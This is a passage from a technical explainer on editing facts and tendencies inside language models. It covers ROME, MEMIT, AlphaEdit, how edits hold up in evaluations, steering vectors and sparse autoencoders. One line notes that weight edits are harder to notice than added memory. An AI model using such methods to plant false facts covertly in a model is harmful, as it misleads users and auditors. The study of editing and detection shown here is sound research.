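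ROME requires the new pair to be exact. MEMIT adds the errors on the new pairs to the errors on the old ones and minimises the total. If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over calibration text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

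In the worked example with $\lambda = 1$, this formula would move the output for (1, 0) only 40% of the way, to (0.6, 0.4). A smaller $\lambda$ would bring it closer to (0, 1) but disturb other keys more. This compromise makes it possible to edit many facts in one matrix, but makes each edit a little weaker. When only a few facts were edited, ROME's edits carried over better to reworded prompts.

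MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, because several small changes should do less damage than one large one. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose by causal tracing. For each fact, it first finds the residual stream that layer 8 should produce. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Changing one layer alters the keys in the next, so MEMIT runs the model again after each step.

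After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the reworded prompts. For similar subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, the same as choosing between the two answers at random. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.4% on the edited prompts but left the model unable to write normal text.

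The same algebra can be used on models other than standard transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies MEMIT's formula to models that generate text by filling in masked words.

### Using directions that stored facts leave free

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this trade-off by writing new facts only in directions where the old keys have no component.

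The method collects a sample of keys $K_0$ for facts it should preserve and looks for directions at right angles to all of them. It finds these by breaking $K_0K_0^\top$ into its eigenvectors, each of which is a direction with a number, the eigenvalue, for how strongly the keys use it. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero are free. If they form the columns of $U$, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the free directions and removes the rest. Multiplying any edit $\Delta$ by $P$ then protects the sampled keys:

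$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the worked example, the eigenvalues of $C$ are 3 and 1. Neither is zero, so the stored keys use both directions and AlphaEdit would have no room to write anything. Suppose instead that every stored key were a multiple of (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) would be free, and an exact edit within it would give

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stores the new pair and returns (1, 1) unchanged. But it also sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), a larger change than ROME made, because the guarantee covers only the stored keys in the sample and none of them pointed that way.

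For a real edit, AlphaEdit also limits the size of the change and protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys form $K_p$:

$$\Delta P = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Eigenvalues in real models are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. They usually estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia.

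In a test of 2,000 CounterFact edits made in batches of 100, the method led Llama 3 8B to prefer the new answer for 98.9% of the edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The score for similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the mathematical guarantee didn't prevent spillover to the subjects most at risk. In GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.6% on the edited prompts, which left little room for improvement.

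Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores with the published code. The method also worked in Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded, and in two smaller Llama 3.2 models. It failed in Gemma-2-2B, where only 45.3% of edits succeeded, and in Phi-3, where only 48.9% did. Gemma-2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the value that the edit writes. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because the model preferred the false answer in 46.4% of cases even before editing, far more often than the other models, so the test may not have worked properly on it.

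Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, the success rate was 48% to 49% in all four models they tested. GPT-J's rate was back at 97.8% after 10,000, but they couldn't tell whether the recovery was real or caused by a fault in the evaluation. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even when the probabilities looked good. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the incoherent text in the unedited models but not in the edited ones.

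### Keeping edits outside the original weights

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit overwrite part of the checkpoint. Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in added memory. Meng and colleagues describe one of these, SERAC, which sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters. Its developers had tested it on up to 75 edits.

A simple version could store a list of edited keys, each with a replacement value. When the model computed a key close enough to one on the list, the software would use the replacement value. Otherwise, it would use $W$. In the worked example, the list's only entry would return (0, 1) for keys near (1, 0), while (1, 2) and (0, 1) would stay as they were.

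It is hard to decide what counts as close. If the limit is too strict, a reworded question gets the old answer, and if it is too loose, similar subjects get the new one. With added memory, a user can remove an edit by deleting its entry. However, the memory needs extra code to run, and anyone who copies only the original weight files gets a model without the edits. A ROME edit is part of the checkpoint, which also makes it harder to notice. A later section covers how to detect such changes.

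### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Two results seemed to support ROME. Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, and when Meng and colleagues tried edits in every layer of GPT-2 XL, those in the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts. But both results were averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, it should also help to choose the best layer to edit for each one.

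Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact, they measured the tracing effect in several layers and then edited those layers one at a time with ROME. They recorded how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

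They then calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits worked anyway.

Causal tracing may have predicted editing success poorly partly because ROME succeeded almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results with measures for reworded prompts and similar subjects. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task from inserting a false fact to erasing a true one or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest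 when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Where a fact is stored is then a poor guide to where a new one can be written. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best.

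Tracing a single fact is also unreliable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the strongest layer was 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location and 18 or 14 for the Space Needle's, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but consistent with Zhang and Nanda's finding, described in the previous section, that the peak in the middle layers depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

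Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Behemoth*. They trained a model with 31 million weights and six blocks on facts about 120,000 made-up subjects. Each subject had six attributes, each with 400 possible values. Because the model had learned nothing else, they could check exactly what an edit changed. In the patching experiment, they used swapped subjects instead of noise.

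Patching identified the first block as the most important at the subject's name, and ROME also worked best on that block. With fine-tuning, however, training the MLP or attention part of any single block was enough to change one fact. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts together, training the last block was among the best ways to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, though the patching results barely indicated this.

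The two editing methods probably differ because of where they act. ROME changes what the model retrieves at the subject's name, so it depends on later layers carrying that information forward, which is the same route that patching measures. Fine-tuning can change the computation at any token, including the last one, where it can alter the answer directly. The original ROME experiments already gave a hint of this, since the best layer for fine-tuning GPT-2 XL was layer 1, far from the layers that tracing had identified.

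Behemoth also shows that editing one fact can leave the facts that depend on it unchanged. In one version of the data, the first attribute always determined the second. ROME changed the first attribute every time, but the second changed to match in only 90% of cases. Another version had chains of facts, such as a person working for a company and therefore living in the company's town. Changing the employer almost never changed the town with any of the methods tested.

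If the layer can't be chosen by tracing, the simplest alternative is to try several layers and compare the results on prompts not used in the edit. This is practical for a single fact, since each ROME edit takes seconds. For larger jobs, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing the layer from gradients for the old and new answers, which avoids a full edit in every candidate layer.

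## Do edited facts hold up in ordinary use?

Most of the success rates in the previous section came from short tests with fixed wording. Edited models usually do worse when they write whole answers, follow instructions or use the new fact to answer a different question. Some methods still correct most mistakes when tested on one edit at a time, but making many edits in a row often damages the model.

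Researchers normally test an edit in three ways. They repeat the original prompt (efficacy), reword it (generalisation), and check that answers about unrelated things stay the same (specificity).

These tests can be lenient. CounterFact, for example, only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. If a model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris gives "Paris" a probability of 3%, "Seattle" 2% and "the" 40%, the edit counts as a success even though the model wouldn't write "Paris".

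### Tests that supply part of the answer

Many evaluations go through the target answer one token at a time. The model predicts a token, and the software puts the correct token in its place before asking for the next one. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The score is the proportion of correct predictions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}) = y^*_t\right]$$

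Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y^*_1$ to $y^*_n$ are the tokens of the target answer. In ordinary use, the model isn't given those tokens, so one early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The correct answer is John Russell Hind, but the original model answers "Aubert". Suppose that each of Hind's names is one token and that an edit has failed, so the model still begins with "Aubert". A test with teacher forcing marks this token as wrong, then supplies "John" and has the model predict the next token. If the model then gets "Russell" and "Hind" right, it scores 67%. On 1,000 such questions, an unedited Llama 3 8B scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and only 18.1% when it wrote its own answers.

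Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices inflate the results. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and, for each model, kept the ones it got wrong. They corrected these mistakes one at a time, starting from the original model for every edit. The average success rate across methods and models was 95.6% in the usual tests and 38.9% in conditions closer to normal use.

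To find out why, they changed the test step by step, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, correct tokens supplied | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
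| Model writes its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole answer must be right | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE keep new facts in added memory. GRACE was the most sensitive to instructions. When the software cut answers off at the target's length, adding instructions reduced GRACE's accuracy from 99.2% to 0.3%, presumably because the extra text changed the activations too much for GRACE to match the question to the stored fact.

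Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop for ROME, MEMIT and FT-M. Edited models often kept writing after the right answer. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Software could trim repetition more easily than a false addition to a correct answer.

### Instructions, multiple choice and negation

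In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why an edit can work when the prompt keeps its original wording but fail when a user gives an instruction. They added random noise to the value vector that an edit writes and measured how much noise it tolerated before recall fell below 90%. An edit to a single fact tolerated noise of size 92.9 on average. When they changed several facts about one subject together, the limit fell to 23.3. Rewording the prompt shifted the layer's output by slightly more than this, so the model lost the new facts. Replacing the matrix $C$ with the identity, as described in the previous section, reduced the shift to within the limit.

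Their method, RoSE, makes this replacement and averages gradients over several wordings when it computes the new value. On 2,000 instruction-style questions, it scored 87.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 35.9% for MEMIT, 34.3% for AlphaEdit and 75.1% for the best earlier method for this task. The unedited model scored 22.4%. RoSE hardly affected answers about other subjects. It did much worse on details about people from long conversations, scoring 24.5 out of 100, up from 9.4 before editing. It also needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it doesn't suit facts that arrive one by one.

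Gu and colleagues tested whether edited models would choose the new answer when the old one was also an option. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with three methods, then gave the model multiple-choice questions and told it to answer from its own memory.

| Method | Correct tokens supplied | Model writes its own answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
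| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

In another comparison, after editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model chose the new answer less often than before and chose "uncertain" more often. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance because the model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it over the old one. They take this as evidence that the edit never replaced the original memory. A simpler explanation is that the question mentions the old answer, which could make the model more likely to choose it. But AlphaEdit did well even though its questions also mentioned the old answer, so the test does separate the methods.

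Another check is whether the edited model handles negation correctly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not give that answer after "is not". The researchers made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. On ZsRE, another common dataset, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%.

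The location of the edit helps to explain this. ROME, MEMIT and similar methods act mainly at the last token of the subject's name, "Darrieux". In this sentence "not" comes after the name, and a transformer's activations at one word can't depend on later words. The edit therefore adds the same vector at the name whether or not the sentence is negated, and any adjustment for the negation has to happen in later parts of the model.

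Edited facts sometimes hold up in ordinary use. On a fourth dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, models edited with MEMIT gave the new answer for 77.5% of ordinary prompts but only 6.2% of negated ones, where it would be wrong. The other eight methods did about as well on the negated prompts, which contradicts the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset. The main results also lack figures for unedited models, so some of the errors may come from the models' general weakness with negation rather than from the edits.

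Liu and colleagues also asked models whether the edited statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements to be true. Guessing would give 50%, so the model usually rejected statements that it had completed with the new answer.

### Other questions about the same subject

The specificity test often repeats the edited question with a different subject. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the test question might be who founded Amazon. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) also asked other questions about the edited subject in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. This table gives GPT-J's average probabilities for the edited answer, then the correct answer.

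| Example question | No edit | ROME | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3% / 9.4% | 2.5% / 8.4% | 0.7% / 8.7% |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% / 7.0% | 54.2% / 1.8% | 10.2% / 3.5% |
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3% / 5.2% | 41.0% / 18.0% | 11.1% / 17.2% |

The edit had little effect on questions like the one about Amazon, but it gave "Steve Jobs" and similar answers a probability of 54.2% when the question asked for something else about the subject, such as a date. As with negation, this happens because the edit adds the same vector at "Microsoft" whatever the question is.

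To answer the question about college, the model has to recall the new founder and then where that person studied. Editing raised the average probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%. But it raised the probability of repeating the edited name much more, and that name was the more likely of the two answers in about 65% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, LTI (Learn the Inference), first puts the new fact in the prompt of an unedited model. It then constrains the edit so that the edited model's internal steps resemble the unedited model's steps on that prompt. LTI greatly reduced repetition of the edited name, though the score for reworded prompts fell slightly, from 99.3% to 96.3%. It doesn't solve the problem with negation. In Liu and colleagues' CounterFact test, adding LTI to MEMIT only reduced the share of negated prompts that produced the new answer from 69.4% to 66.9%.

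### Which other answers should change?

Changing one fact should also change the answers to questions that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that someone lives in Japan instead of France, it should also say that the capital of the country they live in is Tokyo instead of Paris. Edits often fail to make these further changes, as happened in Iofinova and Alistarh's experiment with employers and towns.

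Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, make the goal precise by dividing prompts into a set $Q^+$, whose answers should change, and a set $Q^-$, whose answers should not. If $p$ and $p'$ are the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit, and $q$ contains the desired ones, the edit should satisfy

$$d(p', q) \le \eta \ \text{ on } Q^+, \qquad d(p', p) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ on } Q^-$$

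where $d$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are the permitted errors.

The formula doesn't specify which prompts belong in each set, and the request to change a fact rarely makes this clear. The same replacement of "France" with "Japan" can have different consequences depending on the reason for it. If the person in the example has just moved to Japan, their native language is probably still French. If the old record was wrong and they have lived in Japan all their life, the answer about their language may be wrong too.

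An edit's consequences are harder to judge when the new fact is false. Suppose an edit puts the Space Needle in Paris. If the tower was moved there, it was still built in Seattle. If it was always there, many answers about its history need to change, and no real record exists to check them against. A low score on consequences may therefore reflect an unclear request as well as a weak method. When an edit corrects a real mistake, evaluators can check the facts that should follow from it.

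Luo and colleagues tested how far changes to facts spread in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts from broad to specific, such as what the DNA double helix is, how it changed molecular biology and when scientists discovered it. Edits made with AlphaEdit often spread too far, especially when they changed broad facts. Changes made with ReLearn, a method for removing knowledge, mostly didn't reach related facts. Using more training examples could also make the changed facts contradict the rest of the model's knowledge.

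### Many edits in one model

In 2024, most editing methods could make only a few dozen changes before a model's general abilities declined. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models one fact at a time and tested them on general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. With fewer than 20 edits, most methods did little harm to Llama 2 7B. One method, KN, ruined the model in fewer than ten edits, while PMET, a variant of MEMIT, preserved its abilities after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models produced either nothing or random characters for every prompt. Larger models lost their abilities more slowly with ROME, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT.

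New edits can also erase earlier ones. Yang and colleagues corrected 1,000 answers one after another in three models. At the end, ROME and MEMIT had at most 0.2% of the corrections right when the models wrote their own answers. FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%, but it scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but got at most 2.2% of the corrections right. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 changes in one batch, but no combination of method and batch size got above 30% in Llama 3 8B.

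Newer methods partly solve this by protecting the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does. Liu and colleagues added this protection to all the methods in their negation study, where MEMIT's success rate was 98.2% after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Without the protection, MEMIT's rate was 65.7% in Fang and colleagues' test, even though that test used an easier standard. But Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3's scores on general benchmarks still fell steadily as AlphaEdit made more changes. UltraEdit, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, can handle a million edits, but it barely improved the multiple-choice results after 1,000.

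Changing a fact back may not restore the model's earlier state. Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits, replaced the new answers with false ones and then repeated the original edits. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the answer from the latest edit in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. They attribute the decline to traces of the conflicting edits. By the third round, the model had also received three times as many edits, which could explain part of the decline. Comparing it with a model that had received 3,000 unrelated edits would help separate the two causes.

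### Updating a model that writes code

Programming libraries change often, so a model that writes code can soon be out of date. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested whether editing could teach models about such changes. They invented 140 changes so that no model could have seen the new versions in training. For example, they renamed `tuple` to `create_tuple` and made `max` return both the largest number and its position. They then ran the models' programs in a version of Python that included the changes.

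The study covered seven methods and three models with about 7 billion weights each. A model passed a problem if at least one of its five attempts passed all the tests. The unedited models' baseline is 100%, and the ranges show the lowest and highest scores among the three models.

| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Other functions, one edit | Other functions, successive edits |
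|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 64–69% | 52–58% | 83–93% | 81–95% |
| FT-L | 63–68% | 26–42% | 80–92% | 33–40% |
| A-GRACE | 62–66% | 2–61% | 82–94% | 0–95% |
| MALMEN | 44–57% | 0% | 61–68% | 0% |
| PMET | 25–65% | 0% | 37–91% | 0% |
| ROME | 26–55% | 0% | 36–75% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 23–58% | 0% | 28–81% | 0% |

With the last four methods, successive edits reduced every model's score to zero, even on problems unrelated to the edits. Many of the programs weren't valid code. After edits with PMET, one model wrote "def" over and over.

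The scores for single edits also overstate how much the models had learned, because a model can pass a problem without using the changed function. For example, it can avoid `max` by sorting a list and taking the last item. Chhetri and colleagues therefore looked at problems for which the unedited model had used the changed function. With GRACE, CodeLlama passed 41% of these problems but used the function correctly in only 13%. On another set of problems with no workaround, no method got any model to pass more than 20%. Every score on that set is a multiple of 10%, so the set was probably very small.

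GRACE did so little damage because it leaves the original weights alone. But it rarely taught the model the new function, and it also made few of Yang and colleagues' corrections. It may score well after many edits partly because the stored edits seldom take effect.

Chhetri and colleagues recommend counting correct uses of the changed function separately from passed tests. They also suggest that new methods treat invalid code and valid but incorrect code as separate problems.

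### Editing, retrieval and fine-tuning

The main alternative to editing facts is retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Gu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of the two. The unedited Llama 3 chose the correct answer 88.5% of the time when given a passage that supported it. With AlphaEdit, the model chose that answer 79.4% of the time without the passage and 93.5% with it. The comparison favours retrieval because the right passage was always provided, whereas a real search sometimes fails to find it. But a passage that supported the old answer reduced AlphaEdit's score to 5.9%, so an edited model may return to its old answer if its prompt contains an outdated document.

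Results for fine-tuning are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' long series of corrections, FT-M kept the most corrections, but the model lost most of its unrelated knowledge. Luo and colleagues found LoRA, the low-rank form of fine-tuning, too unstable for continual updates, but found that editing worked well with few examples.

Editing is most promising for a small number of important corrections. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 82.0% of ZsRE questions and 87.7% of CounterFact questions when given one ROME edit at a time. These edits add nothing to the prompt and need no search system. A person can also check a few edits by hand, testing each one with instructions, with other questions about the same subject, and for the consequences that matter for the intended use.

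Editing can also adjust how confident a model is in an answer. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) presents SoftEdit, a method for questions on which people disagree. It uses the spread of people's answers to guide how uncertain the model should be. This may avoid some of the difficulty with the consequences of a changed fact, because SoftEdit doesn't have to replace one fact with another. It looks up stored edits for each question, and searching a few thousand of them is fast even on an ordinary processor. However, it treats the human answers as reliable, so careless or mistaken ones could make the model uncertain about a question that has a clear answer.

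## How are general tendencies strengthened or removed?

A cheerful tone can appear in an answer about anything, so unlike the Space Needle, it has no single key to edit. The same is true of sentiment, sycophancy or a habit of answering in French. To change such a tendency, researchers usually look for a corresponding direction in the residual stream. They can then push the stream along that direction or remove the direction from the stream.

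### Finding a direction

Suppose someone wants a model to write more cheerfully. The simplest method, called difference in means, runs the model on a set of cheerful texts $P$ and a matching set of gloomy texts $N$. It records the residual stream $h$ after a chosen block and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their topics and language, should mostly cancel out. If the cheerful average is (3, 1) and the gloomy average is (1, 2), the steering vector $v$ is (2, −1). While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of it:

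$$h \to h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). A negative $\alpha$ should make the text gloomier.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular version called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). Each pair of prompts contains the same multiple-choice question but ends with a different answer, "A" or "B", and CAA records the activation at that letter. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the desired answer so that the vector wouldn't just encode the difference between the letters. They chose a layer by testing every layer on separate questions.

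Researchers can also extract the vector from prompts alone or answers alone, using either the last token or an average over all tokens (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026). Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use averages over tokens and represent each character trait as a single direction. Researchers can use them to monitor a trait as well as control it, because the product $h \cdot v$ is large when an activation $h$ points strongly along $v$.

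### Removing a direction

Subtracting a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even where the tendency was absent. Projection removes only as much of the direction as the activation contains. If $d$ is a direction of length one, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 2)$, the dot product $h \cdot d$ is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the formula subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) from $h$ and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The result has no component along $d$, since −0.32 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0. An activation of (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to $d$, would stay the same.

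Projection can still remove too much, because the directions for different concepts often overlap. If politeness corresponded to (1, 0) in this example, removing $d$ from a purely polite activation would reduce its politeness from 1 to 0.64. Zero may also be an unusual value for the component along $d$. If the component averages 1.5 on ordinary text, setting it to 0 takes the model away from its normal state. Replacing it with its average over calibration text avoids this.

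### Making the change permanent

Adding $\alpha v$ after a block at every token is equivalent to adding $\alpha v$ to the bias of the block's last MLP step, if that step has a bias and the model adds the step's output directly to the stream. Many current models have no such bias, so the alternative is to change the MLP's output columns. If one neuron had an activation of 2 on every token, adding $\alpha v / 2$ to its column $d_i$ would add $\alpha v$ to the stream each time. But if the activation varied between 1 and 3, the steering would vary between 0.5 and 1.5 times the intended strength.

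Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, avoid relying on one neuron by using least squares to fit a change to the whole output matrix. They start from an instruction such as "Sum the numbers". They run Gemma 3 1B with and without it and record the difference $\delta_i$ in the attention part's output at each token. The single vector $\delta$ that best replaces all of these differences minimises

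$$\sum_i \lVert \delta - \delta_i \rVert^2$$

and the solution is their average. This helps explain why simple averages work for steering. Mazzawi and colleagues also change the matrices that feed the neurons, so part of the effect still depends on the token.

They computed each edit from five or ten examples and then tested the edited model without the instruction:

| Task | Original model, instruction in the prompt | Edited model, no instruction |
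|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a capital's country | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Give the first item in a list | 83.3% | 31.7% |

The arithmetic result is the best of ten checks, each on 20 new problems, and the translation scores measure similarity in meaning. After a made-up dictionary of 32 entries was written into the weights, the model recalled 91% of the entries when questions used the same wordings as the edit, but only 43% when the wordings were new.

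Even an exact change to a bias can behave differently from steering. Tan and colleagues added their vector only at the last token, but a bias acts on every token, including those in the user's question, and attention carries the effects to later tokens. In Gemma, the normalisation after the MLP also rescales whatever the edit adds.

Removal has a permanent form too. For a single direction, the new weights are

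$$W' = (I - dd^\top)\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Whatever the input, the new matrix can't write anything along $d$. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe a method called ProFS that applies this to selected MLP output matrices, with several directions at once, to reduce toxic language. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write along those directions, so the effect is weaker than removing them from the stream itself. A permanent change suits a fault that should never appear, such as the repetition loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B that the next section covers.

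### Why steering fails on some prompts

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues examined individual prompts in 40 datasets, most of them about a model's opinions and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each prompt, they varied $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit difference between the desired answer and the other answer, and fitted a line. If the difference rose steadily from −3 to 3 over that range, the slope would be 2. A negative slope means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

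Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the vector had the reverse effect on nearly half of the prompts, even though it could look useful on average. The answer format explained some of the variation. Many vectors worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter, although the training examples were balanced. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Vectors that worked well usually still worked, but less strongly, after a change to the system prompt or the user's message.

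Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict these failures, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. One good predictor is how similar the difference between the positive and negative examples is from one training pair to the next. Suppose one tendency produces the differences (1, 1) and (1, 1), while another produces (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both average to (1, 1), but for the second tendency that vector matches neither difference. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

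Rewriting the training prompts helped less. The seven prompt formats Braun compared produced vectors with clearly different directions but similar success rates. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction can't represent some behaviours well. Both predictors use activations that the researcher has already recorded, so checking them before steering takes little extra work. In these experiments, the model chose between two answers, which is easier to measure than the tone of a whole page.

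### Sparse autoencoders

Difference in means requires choosing in advance which tendency to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits activations into many candidate features without labeled data. Single neurons are often poor candidates because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models use overlapping directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

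An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

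$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the features that are active. The second term forces the SAE to describe each activation with only a few features. In one SAE that Jørgensen and Hansen used, from a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, about 10 of 131,000 features are active at a time.

Each feature $f$ has a row $w_f$ in the decoder matrix, which serves as its direction. To steer with it, researchers often fix its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$ and keep the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to rebuild. The result simplifies to

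$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

This is a steering vector whose strength adjusts to how active the feature already is.

The main drawback is the computation and storage needed to train an SAE if the model doesn't already have one. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so an SAE with 131,072 features for one layer has two matrices of 3,584 × 131,072. Together they hold about 940 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as the language model. A billion tokens of calibration text would produce about 7 terabytes of activations at two bytes per number. Training on them would take around 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on a single Nvidia H100 running efficiently, and producing the activations would take longer. Real projects may need several times as much text and repeated runs to find good settings.

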